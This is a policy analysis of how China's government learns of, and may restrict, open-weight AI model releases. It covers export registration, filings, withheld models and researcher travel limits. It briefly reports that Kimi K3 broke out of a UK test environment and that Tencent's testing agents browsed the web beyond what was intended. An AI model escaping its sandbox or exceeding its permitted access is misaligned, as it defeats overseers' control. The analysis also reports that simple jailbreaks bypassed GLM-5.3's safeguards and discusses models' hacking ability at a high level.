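Local ownership may also make it easier to stop a release. A local government that owns part of a company can pass on the central government's wishes privately, and a laboratory that hopes for more state money has reason to comply. As a shareholder, the local government may learn about a planned release early.

A small stake can give the state a lot of influence if it negotiates for special rights. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including an investment arm of the city of Beijing, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats, which gave officials more say than 1% of the votes would have. The cities' investments in Z.ai look more like ordinary financial stakes. A fund with a few per cent of the shares and no special rights can complain to management but can't stop the company from uploading a model.

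The people who run these funds also answer to the party. If the central leadership clearly ordered Z.ai to withhold a model, a fund manager in Hangzhou would take a serious personal risk by encouraging the company to resist, however much the fund stood to lose. Local shareholders are more likely to argue for a release before the leadership has decided.

The central government often bypasses local officials on the most sensitive matters, as it did in MOFCOM's summer meetings with the laboratories and in halting the listing of Ant, one of Hangzhou's most valuable companies. The 2009 Measures also do not cover nuclear, missile and military technology or technology with both civilian and military uses.

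China's 2024 regulations on exports of items with both civilian and military uses give duties to provincial commerce departments as well as to the Ministry of Commerce, customs and a national coordinating body, according to CISTEC's *中国両用品目輸出管理条例に関する国務院プレスリリース及び商務部談話（QA 形式）* (2024), a Japanese translation of official Chinese statements. The central government can therefore take charge of a sensitive technology and still use the provinces for routine work.

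Local interests are therefore unlikely to defeat a direct order about a model that national leaders already consider dangerous, but they could matter more in cases that no national leader is watching. Under the October draft, somebody would have to decide whether ninth place on a little-known leaderboard makes a model "world-leading", or whether a company's factory data counts as "important". If MOFCOM leaves those questions to the provinces, the city of Beijing could be deciding them for a laboratory in which it owns shares.

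## How much the state knows before weights are published

Until October 2026, Chinese law did not clearly require a company to tell the state before it published a model's weights. Officials could find out through the Communist Party, state shareholders, the internet regulator or the companies themselves, but these channels existed for other purposes. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) created a more direct channel by requiring companies to register in advance any export of the technologies on its draft list. Officials now have a better chance of learning about a release before it happens, but they may still be unable to judge the model before it goes online or to refuse its release.

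### Party organisations and state shareholders

The Communist Party's constitution requires a Party organisation in any workplace with at least three Party members, and Chinese company law requires companies to accommodate it. By official figures, 73% of private companies had one at the end of 2017. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major decisions before managers take them. In a private company, the Party organisation has the narrower formal role of promoting Party policy and seeing that the company obeys the law.

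A laboratory's Party secretary is often also an employee, so he may know a launch date weeks ahead. He reports to a higher Party body, such as one at district level, and could answer quickly if it asked about a model. But he has no general duty to report product launches, and he may fail to report a danger because he doesn't recognise it. No public evidence shows how often Party secretaries pass on release plans.

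A "golden share", like the state's stake in ByteDance, is a small state holding, usually 1%, that carries special rights. Weibo, a social media company, sold a similar stake in a Chinese subsidiary in 2020. It told its American investors that the buyer could appoint one of three directors and veto some decisions on content and financing. A director hears about business plans at board meetings, but the board may not meet in the weeks before a release, or may discuss a new model only in general terms.

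The best-known golden shares are in companies that carry news, video and social media, because the state's main worry there was content. No such stake is publicly known at DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax or Z.ai. Ordinary state investors, such as the cities that own part of Z.ai, learn what the company tells its shareholders. Once a company is listed, stock market rules also limit what it can tell one shareholder privately.

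### What the internet regulator learns from filings

The state's main formal source of information is the filing required by the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. A company that offers the Chinese public an AI service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the national filing.

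A company that only publishes weights falls outside these measures. Article 2 limits them to services for the public in mainland China and exempts companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering such a service. The CAC added that exemption after consulting on a draft in April 2023. The definition of a service provider includes companies that sell access through an API, but it doesn't mention companies that publish model files. A laboratory that put its weights on Hugging Face and ran no service in China would therefore have nothing to file. It is less clear whether the measures cover an upload to ModelScope, because many of the site's users are Chinese, though publishing a file is still different from running a service.

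In practice, the leading laboratories all run chatbots or sell API access in China, so the CAC knows them well. But the filing covers the service, and the measures don't require a company to complete it before publishing the same model's weights. Laboratories that want Chinese customers have a further reason to file, because a technical document of February 2024 directs anyone who builds a public service on another company's model to choose one already on file.

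That document also sets out the tests, which require a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. At least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample must be acceptable. The document tells companies to pay attention to the possible use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test for either. An official who read the results would learn very little about whether a model could break into a power company's network, though they would learn a lot about how it handles Chinese politics.

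### What companies and their partners tell officials

Informal talks can fill that gap if companies are frank. Sheehan and Xu believe that an established laboratory would warn the CAC before releasing a powerful model. Officials probably learned more from MOFCOM's consultations in 2026 than from the filings. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026), Yuyuan Tantian, the account affiliated with the state broadcaster, quoted two lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng on the export draft. They said officials had kept adjusting the draft's technical criteria for AI over several months as the industry advanced, and had adopted several of the companies' suggestions.

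In doing this, officials almost certainly learned what the laboratories were building. But a company discussing how tightly the state should control its models has a reason to play down their dangers.

Some founders also meet the country's leaders. These meetings are rare and the founders choose what to say, so the leaders are more likely to learn who matters in the industry than when a particular model's weights will be published.

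Officials could also ask the companies that help prepare a launch. When MiniMax published the weights of its M3.1 Flash model in October, it named ten chipmakers and six cloud companies that would support the model from the first day, according to *MiniMax M3.1 Flash 开源模型权重，总参数 428B* on the technology site ITHome (IT之家). The list also included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute. First-day support normally takes preparation, so some of these partners probably had technical details, and perhaps the weights, before the public did.

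MiniMax's partners included Nvidia, AMD and cloud companies based abroad. If any of them received the weights early, a government order just before the launch could still prevent publication, but it would come too late to keep every copy in China.

### What officials knew about DeepSeek-R1

R1 is the best test of how well the older channels worked. DeepSeek published R1's weights on 20 January 2025, two months after it opened a preview called R1-Lite on its website and promised to publish the full model. On 26 December 2024 it released V3, the base model for R1. An official who followed the company could have expected R1, although not its exact date or strength.

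The leadership also knew who DeepSeek's founder was. On the day R1 came out, Liang Wenfeng attended a meeting at which Premier Li Qiang asked business people and scholars to comment on the government's annual work report, so somebody must have invited him beforehand. But no public record shows whether he or his colleagues had told officials when R1 would come out or what it could do.

The state would have learned little about R1 through several of its usual channels. DeepSeek was funded by its parent, High-Flyer, and had no outside investors, so no state shareholder could report its plans to the government. DeepSeek already fell under the CAC's rules because it ran a public chatbot, but the CAC's tests were not designed to compare R1 with the best American models.

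Singer and Sheehan write that China's leaders were "seemingly surprised by their developers' success". As evidence, they cite that the leaders then invited AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings, encouraged local governments to adopt AI faster and promised to improve the country's AI laws. Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs on 17 February 2025, which Liang attended, fits this account.

This is reasonable evidence that R1 changed the leaders' opinion of Chinese AI, but it doesn't show that the release itself surprised them. They may have expected a good model and been surprised by the reaction abroad. American investors took a week to react to the published weights, and on 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. If professional investors needed that long to see R1's importance, Chinese officials probably had not seen it before the release. They could have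 known about the company and its plans and still had no reason to step in.

### The interim registration duty

The registration requirement that began on 16 October lasts until the revised export catalogue takes effect. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such an interim requirement, and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

In the answers that 凤凰网 published, MOFCOM listed four situations in which a company must register:

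- It transfers ownership of the technology to somebody abroad.
- It licenses technology in China for use abroad.
- The technology's owner or actual controller changes to a foreign one.
- MOFCOM expressly requires registration for some other reason.

An open release fits best under licensing, since a permissive licence lets anyone use the weights. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing model weights as an example. The registration form also has a field for the circumstances of exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk suggests that this may refer to open-sourcing, or to sharing code between companies in the same group. MiniMax later told investors that it had registered models for open-sourcing, so it evidently read the duty as covering open releases.

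Companies also have to give the recipient, destination, technology code, end use, secrecy grade and estimated value, according to ChinaTalk and Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026). Much of this makes little sense for a free download, which anyone with an internet connection can get. Neither account mentions having to submit test results or a copy of the model. MOFCOM would therefore learn about the planned release and the model's stated use, but would have to find out the model's abilities some other way.

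The exporter judges for itself whether its technology is on the list. This is easy for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but for a smaller model it can depend on the draft's vague top-ten test. A laboratory that believes its model ranks eleventh has no duty to register, so MOFCOM may not learn about the model. MOFCOM also would not learn about a dangerous model that meets none of the listed criteria.

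The duty also covers exports that companies had started but not finished by 16 October. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies with current licences, research partnerships or transfer contracts to check whether they still have technology to deliver. A laboratory that had promised a model's weights before that date but not yet uploaded them would presumably have to register. If the files were already online, the export was complete.

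### The first two registrations

Yuyuan Tantian posted about DeepSeek and MiniMax on the evening of 22 October. According to the Chinese text reproduced by ITHome, both companies had registered and "completed open-sourcing and overseas licensed use". The English translation in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026), a Bloomberg report, is more cautious, saying that they had completed the "procedures" for open-sourcing and overseas licensed use. Exame notes that the account identified no model versions, destination countries or individual documents.

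The next day, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed registration for the open-sourcing and overseas licensing of several models it had recently released or expected to release, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). It didn't name the models.

The dates suggest some candidates. On Saturday 17 October, one day after the duty began, DeepSeek updated its website, app and API to V4.1-Flash-1017 and published the weights at the same time, as ITHome's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 新版本发布* reports. If DeepSeek registered this model before uploading the weights, as the rule requires, registration took about a day at most. DeepSeek may instead have registered it afterwards, decided the rule didn't cover it, or registered a different model.

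The most likely candidate from MiniMax is M3.1 Flash. TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026) reports that the company put the model on its API on Monday 19 October and published the weights that Friday. Publication came a day after Yuyuan Tantian wrote that MiniMax's open-sourcing was complete. If the account meant this model, Bloomberg's "procedures" is the more accurate description, because the weights were not yet public.

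The "expected" models may include a much bigger one from MiniMax, with 2.7 trillion parameters. The Information reported, based on two unnamed sources, that it could be released as early as the third quarter of 2026 (cited in The Decoder, *Chinese AI startup MiniMax plans to open-source a 2.7 trillion parameter model*). Officials who read the technology press could have learned of that plan without any registration system.

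Neither company has said how long registration took. It can have taken at most the six days between MOFCOM's announcement and the post, only four of which were full working days.

It is also unclear why DeepSeek and MiniMax had to register, if these were the models. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, and M3.1 Flash has 428 billion, both far below the draft's limit of 2 trillion. M3.1 Flash might qualify through a ranking, since MiniMax claimed it came top in an office automation test. It might also fall under the entry on AI that searches for vulnerabilities, because of its skill at finding software flaws.

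Or the companies may have been cautious. Registering seems to be a small burden, and a laboratory that does it voluntarily can hope for goodwill from the ministry that will issue its licences. Cooperative companies may therefore give MOFCOM more notice than the rule requires, but they are also the companies most likely to have told officials anyway.

Reuters and Bloomberg described the registrations as "approval", as in The Standard's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use*. Registration is separate from licensing, and MiniMax claimed only to have registered. But state media had a reason to make the process look quick and easy. In a second post on 23 October, Yuyuan Tantian praised the "clear and predictable" compliance route and said that foreign internet users wanted other Chinese models to follow, according to Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. Officials may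 have rushed these two registrations to reassure customers abroad, in which case a model that worried them could wait much longer.

### Having time to evaluate a model

When MiniMax launched M3.1 Flash on 19 October, it advertised the model's hacking-related skills. ITHome's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash 上线* reports a score of 82% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software vulnerabilities. MiniMax also said its own security experts had found the model very good at penetration testing (breaking into systems to find their weaknesses) and at analysing malicious code. An earlier version, offered as Space Bunny without MiniMax's name, had already processed more than 200 trillion tokens for users.

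Officials therefore had public warning that this model might help hackers, unlike in ChinaTalk's fictional GLM 6 scenario, where nobody notices until the weights are out. But only four days passed between the model's launch and the upload of its weights. The gap was twelve days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and there was none for V4.1-Flash-1017.

Four days is enough to run a ready-made hacking test through the API but very little time for a careful study. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before the model's release in 2025 and still described its testing as limited.

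Testing through the API can also miss part of the danger, because a developer can block harmful requests on its own servers but not on a downloader's. Evaluators need the weights to find out what a determined attacker could do. The interim rules are not known to require companies to hand them over.

China has evaluators who could test models for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published tests of how far leading models could help with hacking and with biological and chemical weapons. But no published rule requires a model to be referred to such a team when a company registers it. MOFCOM would have to notice a worrying entry, find evaluators and persuade the company to wait.

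MOFCOM's answers also set no minimum period between registration and export, so as far as they show, a company could register and upload on the same day. A waiting period of two or three weeks would help evaluation more than any extra question on the form, but it would contradict the ministry's promise that open releases can go ahead almost as soon as companies report them.

### Being able to refuse

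The registration duty gives MOFCOM no stated right to reject a release. An official could perhaps leave an application unprocessed, but nothing published explains whether a company must wait for confirmation before exporting.

Beijing probably has another legal route in the Foreign Trade Law, which has long allowed MOFCOM, with the State Council's approval, to temporarily restrict or ban the export of a specific technology that isn't in the catalogue. MOFCOM may have used a related power to create the registration duty, which it said it had imposed "after approval" under Articles 18 and 20 of the law. If the law still allows outright bans of this kind, officials could forbid the release of a particular model without waiting for the final catalogue.

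Officials would have to move fast, because a temporary ban needs a decision from the State Council, and the requesting ministry would need some evidence that the model was dangerous. Calling the founder would be quicker. The founder would have to take the call seriously even if the official had no formal authority to stop the release, because the company depends on the state's goodwill in many other ways.

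### The risk of not registering

In its answers, MOFCOM names no penalty for a company that fails to register. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns only that companies can't ignore the duty to register. The fines and criminal charges for exporting restricted technology without a licence don't obviously apply, because the technologies on the draft list are not yet restricted.

The older rules on registering contracts for technology that companies are free to export carry a practical sanction, because a missing certificate can hold up the exporter's payment. This sanction doesn't affect a laboratory that gives its weights away, which receives no payment for them.

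A laboratory that skips registration risks more in its later dealings with the state. MOFCOM would have reason to scrutinise its next licence application. Z.ai needs national regulators to approve its planned listing in Shanghai and would not want to explain a missing registration to them. MiniMax has told its shareholders that it complied, so omitting a model the rule covered could cause it trouble with them as well as with the ministry.

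These risks matter most to a company that knows its model is on the list. If a laboratory can plausibly claim it thought its model was not on the list, officials would have to show that the model met one of the draft's criteria, perhaps by citing a ranking that the draft does not name. A small laboratory with a 400-billion-parameter model, no public shareholders and no pending licence application could publish first and, if questioned, say it had read the list differently.

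## What companies have held back, and why

Chinese AI companies withheld, delayed or weakened several of their strongest models in 2026, although no published rule required it. If they did so because officials had signalled unease, Beijing may be able to control open releases without a formal ban. But the companies also had commercial and safety reasons, and most of their decisions fit more than one explanation.

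### The releases of 2026

| Launch | Model | What the company did with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of April | Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus | Kept them private |
| April | DeepSeek's V4 | Published them |
| July | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Published them eleven days after launch |
| July (preview) | Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 | Published them on 13 August |
| 14 August | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Published them later that month, after a security review |
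| Late October | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Reduced the model's hacking skills and published them in early November |
| 4 November | Tencent's Hy4 | Reduced the model's hacking skills and published them on 20 November |
| 16 November | Alibaba's Qwen4-Max | Kept them private and promised only smaller open models |
| 23 November | Z.ai's GLM-5.4 | Promised them after more security work, without a date |

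Companies that named a release date roughly kept to it. Moonshot promised the K3.1 Pro weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face. Z.ai said it would release the GLM-5.3 weights in about two weeks and published them in August. If an official had blocked one of these releases after the launch, the company would probably have missed its date by a wide margin. An intervention over GLM-5.4 would be harder to spot because Z.ai has not named a date.

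### Alibaba closes, opens and closes again

Around the start of April, Alibaba launched Qwen3.5-Omni, Qwen3.6-Plus and an image generator within about three days, all without releasing the weights, according to *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026). Many observers saw this as a break with the past. Webster wrote in Transpacifica that it was the first time Alibaba had kept its best model proprietary.

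Alibaba had been keeping its largest models private for two years. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* notes that the Qwen team already distinguished between its open models and a larger closed one in 2024. Alibaba sold Qwen2.5-Max only through its API and did the same with Qwen3-Max in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date*. By spring 2026 it was also withholding kinds of model it used to give away, such as image and video generators.

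Revenue is the best explanation for the spring closures. Alibaba wants $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, which Jordamøn calculates would require more than 40% annual growth. In her Taipei Times column, Thorbecke saw the closures as a way to cover costs and escape a price war. MOFCOM's first known meetings about limiting foreign access came in June, too late to have caused the closures. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all kept publishing their best models, which is why Webster concluded that Alibaba was following its own strategy.

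Alibaba attended the ministry's meetings, but in mid-July it still promised to publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, and it did so on 13 August. This was the first time it had opened a model from its Max class, the largest it makes. Colville credits Xi's speech of 17 July. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* suggests a commercial motive, to draw attention away from Kimi K3 while Moonshot was still steering users to its own app and API. The speech and the launch of K3 came within days of each other, so the date of Alibaba's promise fits both explanations.

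Three months later, Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same as the one whose weights Alibaba released in August, so the hardware needed to run it can't be the reason. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) quotes a press release that promises "smaller-scale" open models soon but gives no names, sizes or date.

Ding and Anderson list Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max's weights private among several moves that followed official signals about the risks of AI. But the October draft would not have required that decision, since it is not yet in force and offers an automatic licence for open releases. A company that only wanted to avoid the new licence would have published the weights before the final rules arrived. The draft explains Alibaba's decision only if the company expected the final version to be stricter or wanted to please the ministry.

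A change in Alibaba's competitive position is at least as likely an explanation for withholding the weights. In July it was trying to catch up with Kimi K3. In November it claimed to have passed K3.1 Pro in coding, though by its own figures the lead on one test was only 75.7% to 75.5%. A company that believes it has the best Chinese model can charge for it, but if it publishes the weights, other cloud companies can offer the same model more cheaply. The Straits Times reported that Alibaba also added security measures to Qwen4-Max, but neither that report nor TecAdmin's says that the company gave a reason for withholding the weights.

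### Security reviews before release

Z.ai's review of GLM-5.3 mostly consisted of warning open-source projects about flaws in their software. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai and Chinese security teams found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. When Z.ai launched the model, it was still notifying the projects, and only 53 of the vulnerabilities were public. Security researchers commonly give developers about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, so a two-week delay can't have been long enough for most of the repairs.

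The review did little to make the model itself harder to misuse. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models in competition with Z.ai, so other testers should check the result.

The delay may also have earned Z.ai some money. According to My Big Plunge, customers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's coding products and API from the first day, but *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a WIRED article that ChinaTechNews republished, describes a limited release to trusted partners. If WIRED is right, Z.ai gave up most of the commercial benefit of those two weeks, and its safety explanation is more convincing.

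Z.ai had attended the ministry's summer meetings too, so officials may have encouraged the review. But the company also had its own reason for the review, as it said the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected. The score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, had risen from 24.4% to 54.4%.

Moonshot tried to weaken K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing cybersecurity material from its training data and from the exercises used in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company said it didn't want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A model can still be very capable without doing that, because the strongest American models are well ahead. Even after the cut, K3.1 Pro did better than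 its predecessor on Moonshot's own hacking test. In the results that IT之家 reproduces, it scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, twenty points more than GLM-5.3. The weights Moonshot published were therefore better at this kind of attack than the ones that had worried Anthropic in September.

Tencent made a similar cut, training Hy4 on finding and repairing software flaws but leaving out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems, as Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Two of Tencent's security laboratories, Xuanwu and Keen, audited the model and found no obvious offensive risk, according to IT之家's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放*. Outsiders can check some of Tencent's reasoning in the system card it published with the weights, but the auditors were Tencent employees.

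Both companies had recently been embarrassed. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute. In October Tencent disclosed that AI agents it was using to test other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it didn't intend, and researchers said that agents linked to its cloud had sought information from Amap, an Alibaba mapping service. Moonshot also had to consider its investors. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot had recently raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion and might list in Hong Kong in early 2027. A cyberattack traced to its newest model could disrupt a listing.

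### When Moonshot must have decided

MOFCOM's draft probably did not cause Moonshot's cuts, although the company announced them eight days after the draft was published. Moonshot had to filter the training data, then train the model and prepare an unrestricted version for comparison. It almost certainly could not have done all this in eight days. Tencent had longer, but it too had to choose its training data well before the launch on 4 November.

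This rules out the possibility that companies changed their models after reading the draft, but officials could still have influenced them, because they had been consulting companies on the technical criteria for months. Moonshot and Tencent could have learned of the government's concerns over the summer, if they took part in those talks or heard about them from others. The draft's publication date is therefore a poor guide to when companies began to respond.

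By contrast, a company can decide to withhold weights on the morning of the launch. The timing of Alibaba's decision is therefore better evidence that the company was reacting to the draft, although a change in sales strategy could have come just as late.

### What each motive predicts

If revenue were the main motive, companies with large cloud businesses would close their models first, because they can make money from hosting them. Start-ups that need attention would stay open longer, and everyone would keep giving away small models. Alibaba fits this pattern well, as does ByteDance, which Thorbecke says has always kept its models closed. Tencent doesn't fit, because it also runs a large cloud service but has published every version of Hy3 and Hy4, including the flagship, which has a licence that lets competitors host it for free. Perhaps Tencent still needs attention more than hosting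 fees, since its models have never been as popular as Qwen.

If concern about misuse explains the restrictions, the best hacking models should face the most, whoever made them, and changes should follow bad test results or incidents. The cuts by Moonshot and Tencent fit this pattern, as does Z.ai's delay. DeepSeek is the main exception. It published V4.1-Flash-1017 the day after the draft appeared, and that model beat K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's hacking test. Ding and Anderson don't list DeepSeek among the companies that made cuts.

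A private instruction to close models would affect the companies that officials had spoken to at roughly the same time, whatever their business model. Alibaba and Z.ai, which were at the summer meetings, both published their best models in August, so any instruction they received in the summer did not require them to withhold everything. In November, both launched flagships without releasing the weights, while Moonshot and Tencent, which Reuters didn't name as participants, released the weights of theirs. An instruction given in the autumn could have produced this pattern. The pattern is the most suggestive evidence of official pressure in the record, but it comes from only two companies, one of which says it will publish its weights. Other companies may have attended the meetings too.

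If companies were anticipating the export rules, they would change the features that the rules single out. Tencent's removal of Hy4's offensive skills fits this, because the draft treats AI that writes attack code more strictly than AI that finds flaws. Hy4 has 770 billion parameters, well below the draft's size limit, so removing those skills would also help Tencent argue that the model isn't restricted at all. But a company that cared only about misuse would probably make the same cuts.

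In July, Webster proposed two signs to watch for. One was a closed-only flagship from a laboratory that had previously opened its best model. Qwen4-Max barely qualifies, because Alibaba had opened a model of that class only once. The other was evidence that open models included limits required by the government. Moonshot and Tencent have described their limits as their own choice, and nobody has published evidence that officials required them.

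Official signals probably influenced what companies removed from their models more than whether they published them. The draft gives companies a reason to reduce their models' hacking skills but very little reason to withhold weights. In the five weeks after it appeared, more of the leading developers published weights than withheld them.

### What laboratory leaders told visitors

Four specialists on China's AI industry collected impressions from July's World AI Conference for the Asia Society, an American organisation, in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended, writes that laboratory leaders said they faced no government pressure to close their models and described Alibaba's more closed approach as a business decision.

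He found this hard to reconcile with press reports that Beijing was considering limits on the most advanced models. He offers three possible explanations: the laboratories had not yet heard about the plans, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restriction was narrower than a general move to closed weights. The first can't be true of every laboratory if Reuters is right that Z.ai and Alibaba were at the meetings. The third fits the later October draft, which left a way to publish weights.

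Chinese executives have good reasons to deny government pressure when they talk to American visitors. Graylin and colleagues report that foreign demand has become the laboratories' main source of growth, and that firms planning to expand abroad often resist selling shares to the state because state ownership can hurt them there. Admitting that officials decide which models they publish would hurt these firms in the same way. An executive who had received a confidential request would also be unlikely to mention it at a conference.

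Still, the leaders' behaviour soon afterwards supports their statements. Within about six weeks of the conference, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai had all published their most capable weights, which would have been very odd if officials were pressing them to stop. The statements are therefore fairly good evidence about July, but no evidence about November. They also don't rule out pressure to delay a release or remove some of a model's abilities.

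The same account gives a reason to doubt that safety alone explains the autumn cuts. Graylin found that the laboratories generally treated safety as complying with government rules, which they already considered burdensome. If that was still true in October, Moonshot and Tencent are more likely to have acted because they expected new rules or feared another embarrassment. But Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models were approaching the point where their hacking abilities, and soon their biological ones, could do real harm. He may have changed his mind as the models improved, or never have shared the general view.

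### Models that nobody announced

The public record contains only models that companies chose to announce. If an official persuaded a founder to shelve a model before its launch, outsiders would probably never hear of it. The record is therefore most likely to omit the cases where informal control worked best, so the many open releases of 2026 can't prove that such control is weak.

The cuts are also hard to measure. Moonshot compared its model with an unrestricted version in a private test, which nobody outside the company has verified. Tencent's audit shows even less about how much ability the company removed, unless someone can compare Hy4 with a version trained on the missing material.

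Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.4 may soon provide better evidence. If the company publishes the weights after a few weeks, as it did with GLM-5.3, its security explanation will look sound. If it keeps selling access and never publishes the weights, the reason could be revenue, official pressure or both.

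## Researchers and companies that leave China

Beijing can put pressure on a laboratory because its founders, staff and computers are in China. If a founder could move the company to Singapore, or a senior researcher could rebuild the model for a foreign employer, an order to withhold weights would be much less effective. Since 2025, the Chinese authorities have made both kinds of departure harder. Their measures are effective against company sales and probably against the departure of well-known people, but they do very little to stop a file of model weights from leaving the country.

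### Limits on travel

In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned them from going. Officials worried that travellers might give away secrets, or that the Americans might have one detained as a bargaining chip. The following month The Information, an American technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, was holding their passports. It is unclear whether officials had asked the company to do this. Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

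By May 2026, government agencies were telling founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek that they needed approval before going abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Officials chose people for their importance to the country as well as their seniority or employer. Some engineers had already been required to report foreign trips, but not necessarily to get permission. In late September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips (*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, The Business Times, 2026).

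Bloomberg's sources were also anonymous, and the industry ministry did not respond to either request for comment. Still, three news organisations described similar measures over a year and a half, so the state probably restricts travel by leading AI specialists. None of the three established how many people are on the list or how often officials refuse permission.

The only published rule is State Council Order 841, in force since 15 September 2026. It lets the commerce ministry and other departments stop Chinese citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Officials must normally give written reasons but can withhold them if an explanation might affect national security, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).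 The order sets no time limit on this ban, although other exit bans in the same article of the order last from six months to three years. National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* found no implementing rules.

The order is much narrower than the approval system that Bloomberg describes, because officials can use this provision only after a violation. The lawyers 宋 and 管 point out in *841 号令深度解读* (2026) that it creates no general requirement for permission to leave. Chinese officials also insist that it will not affect normal travel (Global Times, *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities*, 2026). Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, is more worried about the few people it does affect. He told ETV Bharat that officials define national security so broadly that someone could easily face a ban without even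 the order's basic protections (*China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security*, 2026).

Order 841 may also help officials enforce the interim registration duty. MOFCOM has named no fine for skipping registration, but the duty is part of the technology-export rules. If the laboratory skipped registration and officials claimed a risk to technological security, they could probably use the order to keep its founder in China.

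### Where Chinese researchers train, work and return

How much these limits matter depends on how many of the people who could build a leading model live in China. The most widely used figures come from the Global AI Talent Tracker by MacroPolo, formerly a think tank of the Paulson Institute. MacroPolo looked at researchers whose papers were accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and counted them as Chinese if their first degree came from a Chinese university.

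| Share of the NeurIPS authors studied | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

China employed at most 38% of its own graduates in MacroPolo's 2019 group (11 divided by 29), assuming that everyone working in China had also studied there. By 2022 the maximum had risen to about 60%. The figures don't show how many of these people had come back from abroad, because MacroPolo counts people who returned and people who never left in the same way. They also exclude researchers whose employers don't let them publish.

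Sheehan and his Carnegie colleague Sophie Zhuang measured returns more directly in a later study. They tracked 100 researchers from the 2019 data who had first degrees from China and were at American institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at American universities or companies. At most 13 had returned to China in about six years, since some of the others may have moved to another country or left research.

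Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution used publication records to trace the careers of 201 researchers credited on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had been at an American institution at some point. The study covers one company, which may be unusual, and author lists include people with minor roles.

Together, the studies suggest that China's AI workforce grew mainly because more graduates stayed, and less because emigrants returned. But a few returners are very influential. Yao Shunyu, for example, worked at OpenAI before he became Tencent's chief AI scientist. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that China had done well at bringing such people home, but that these might now be "one way journeys".

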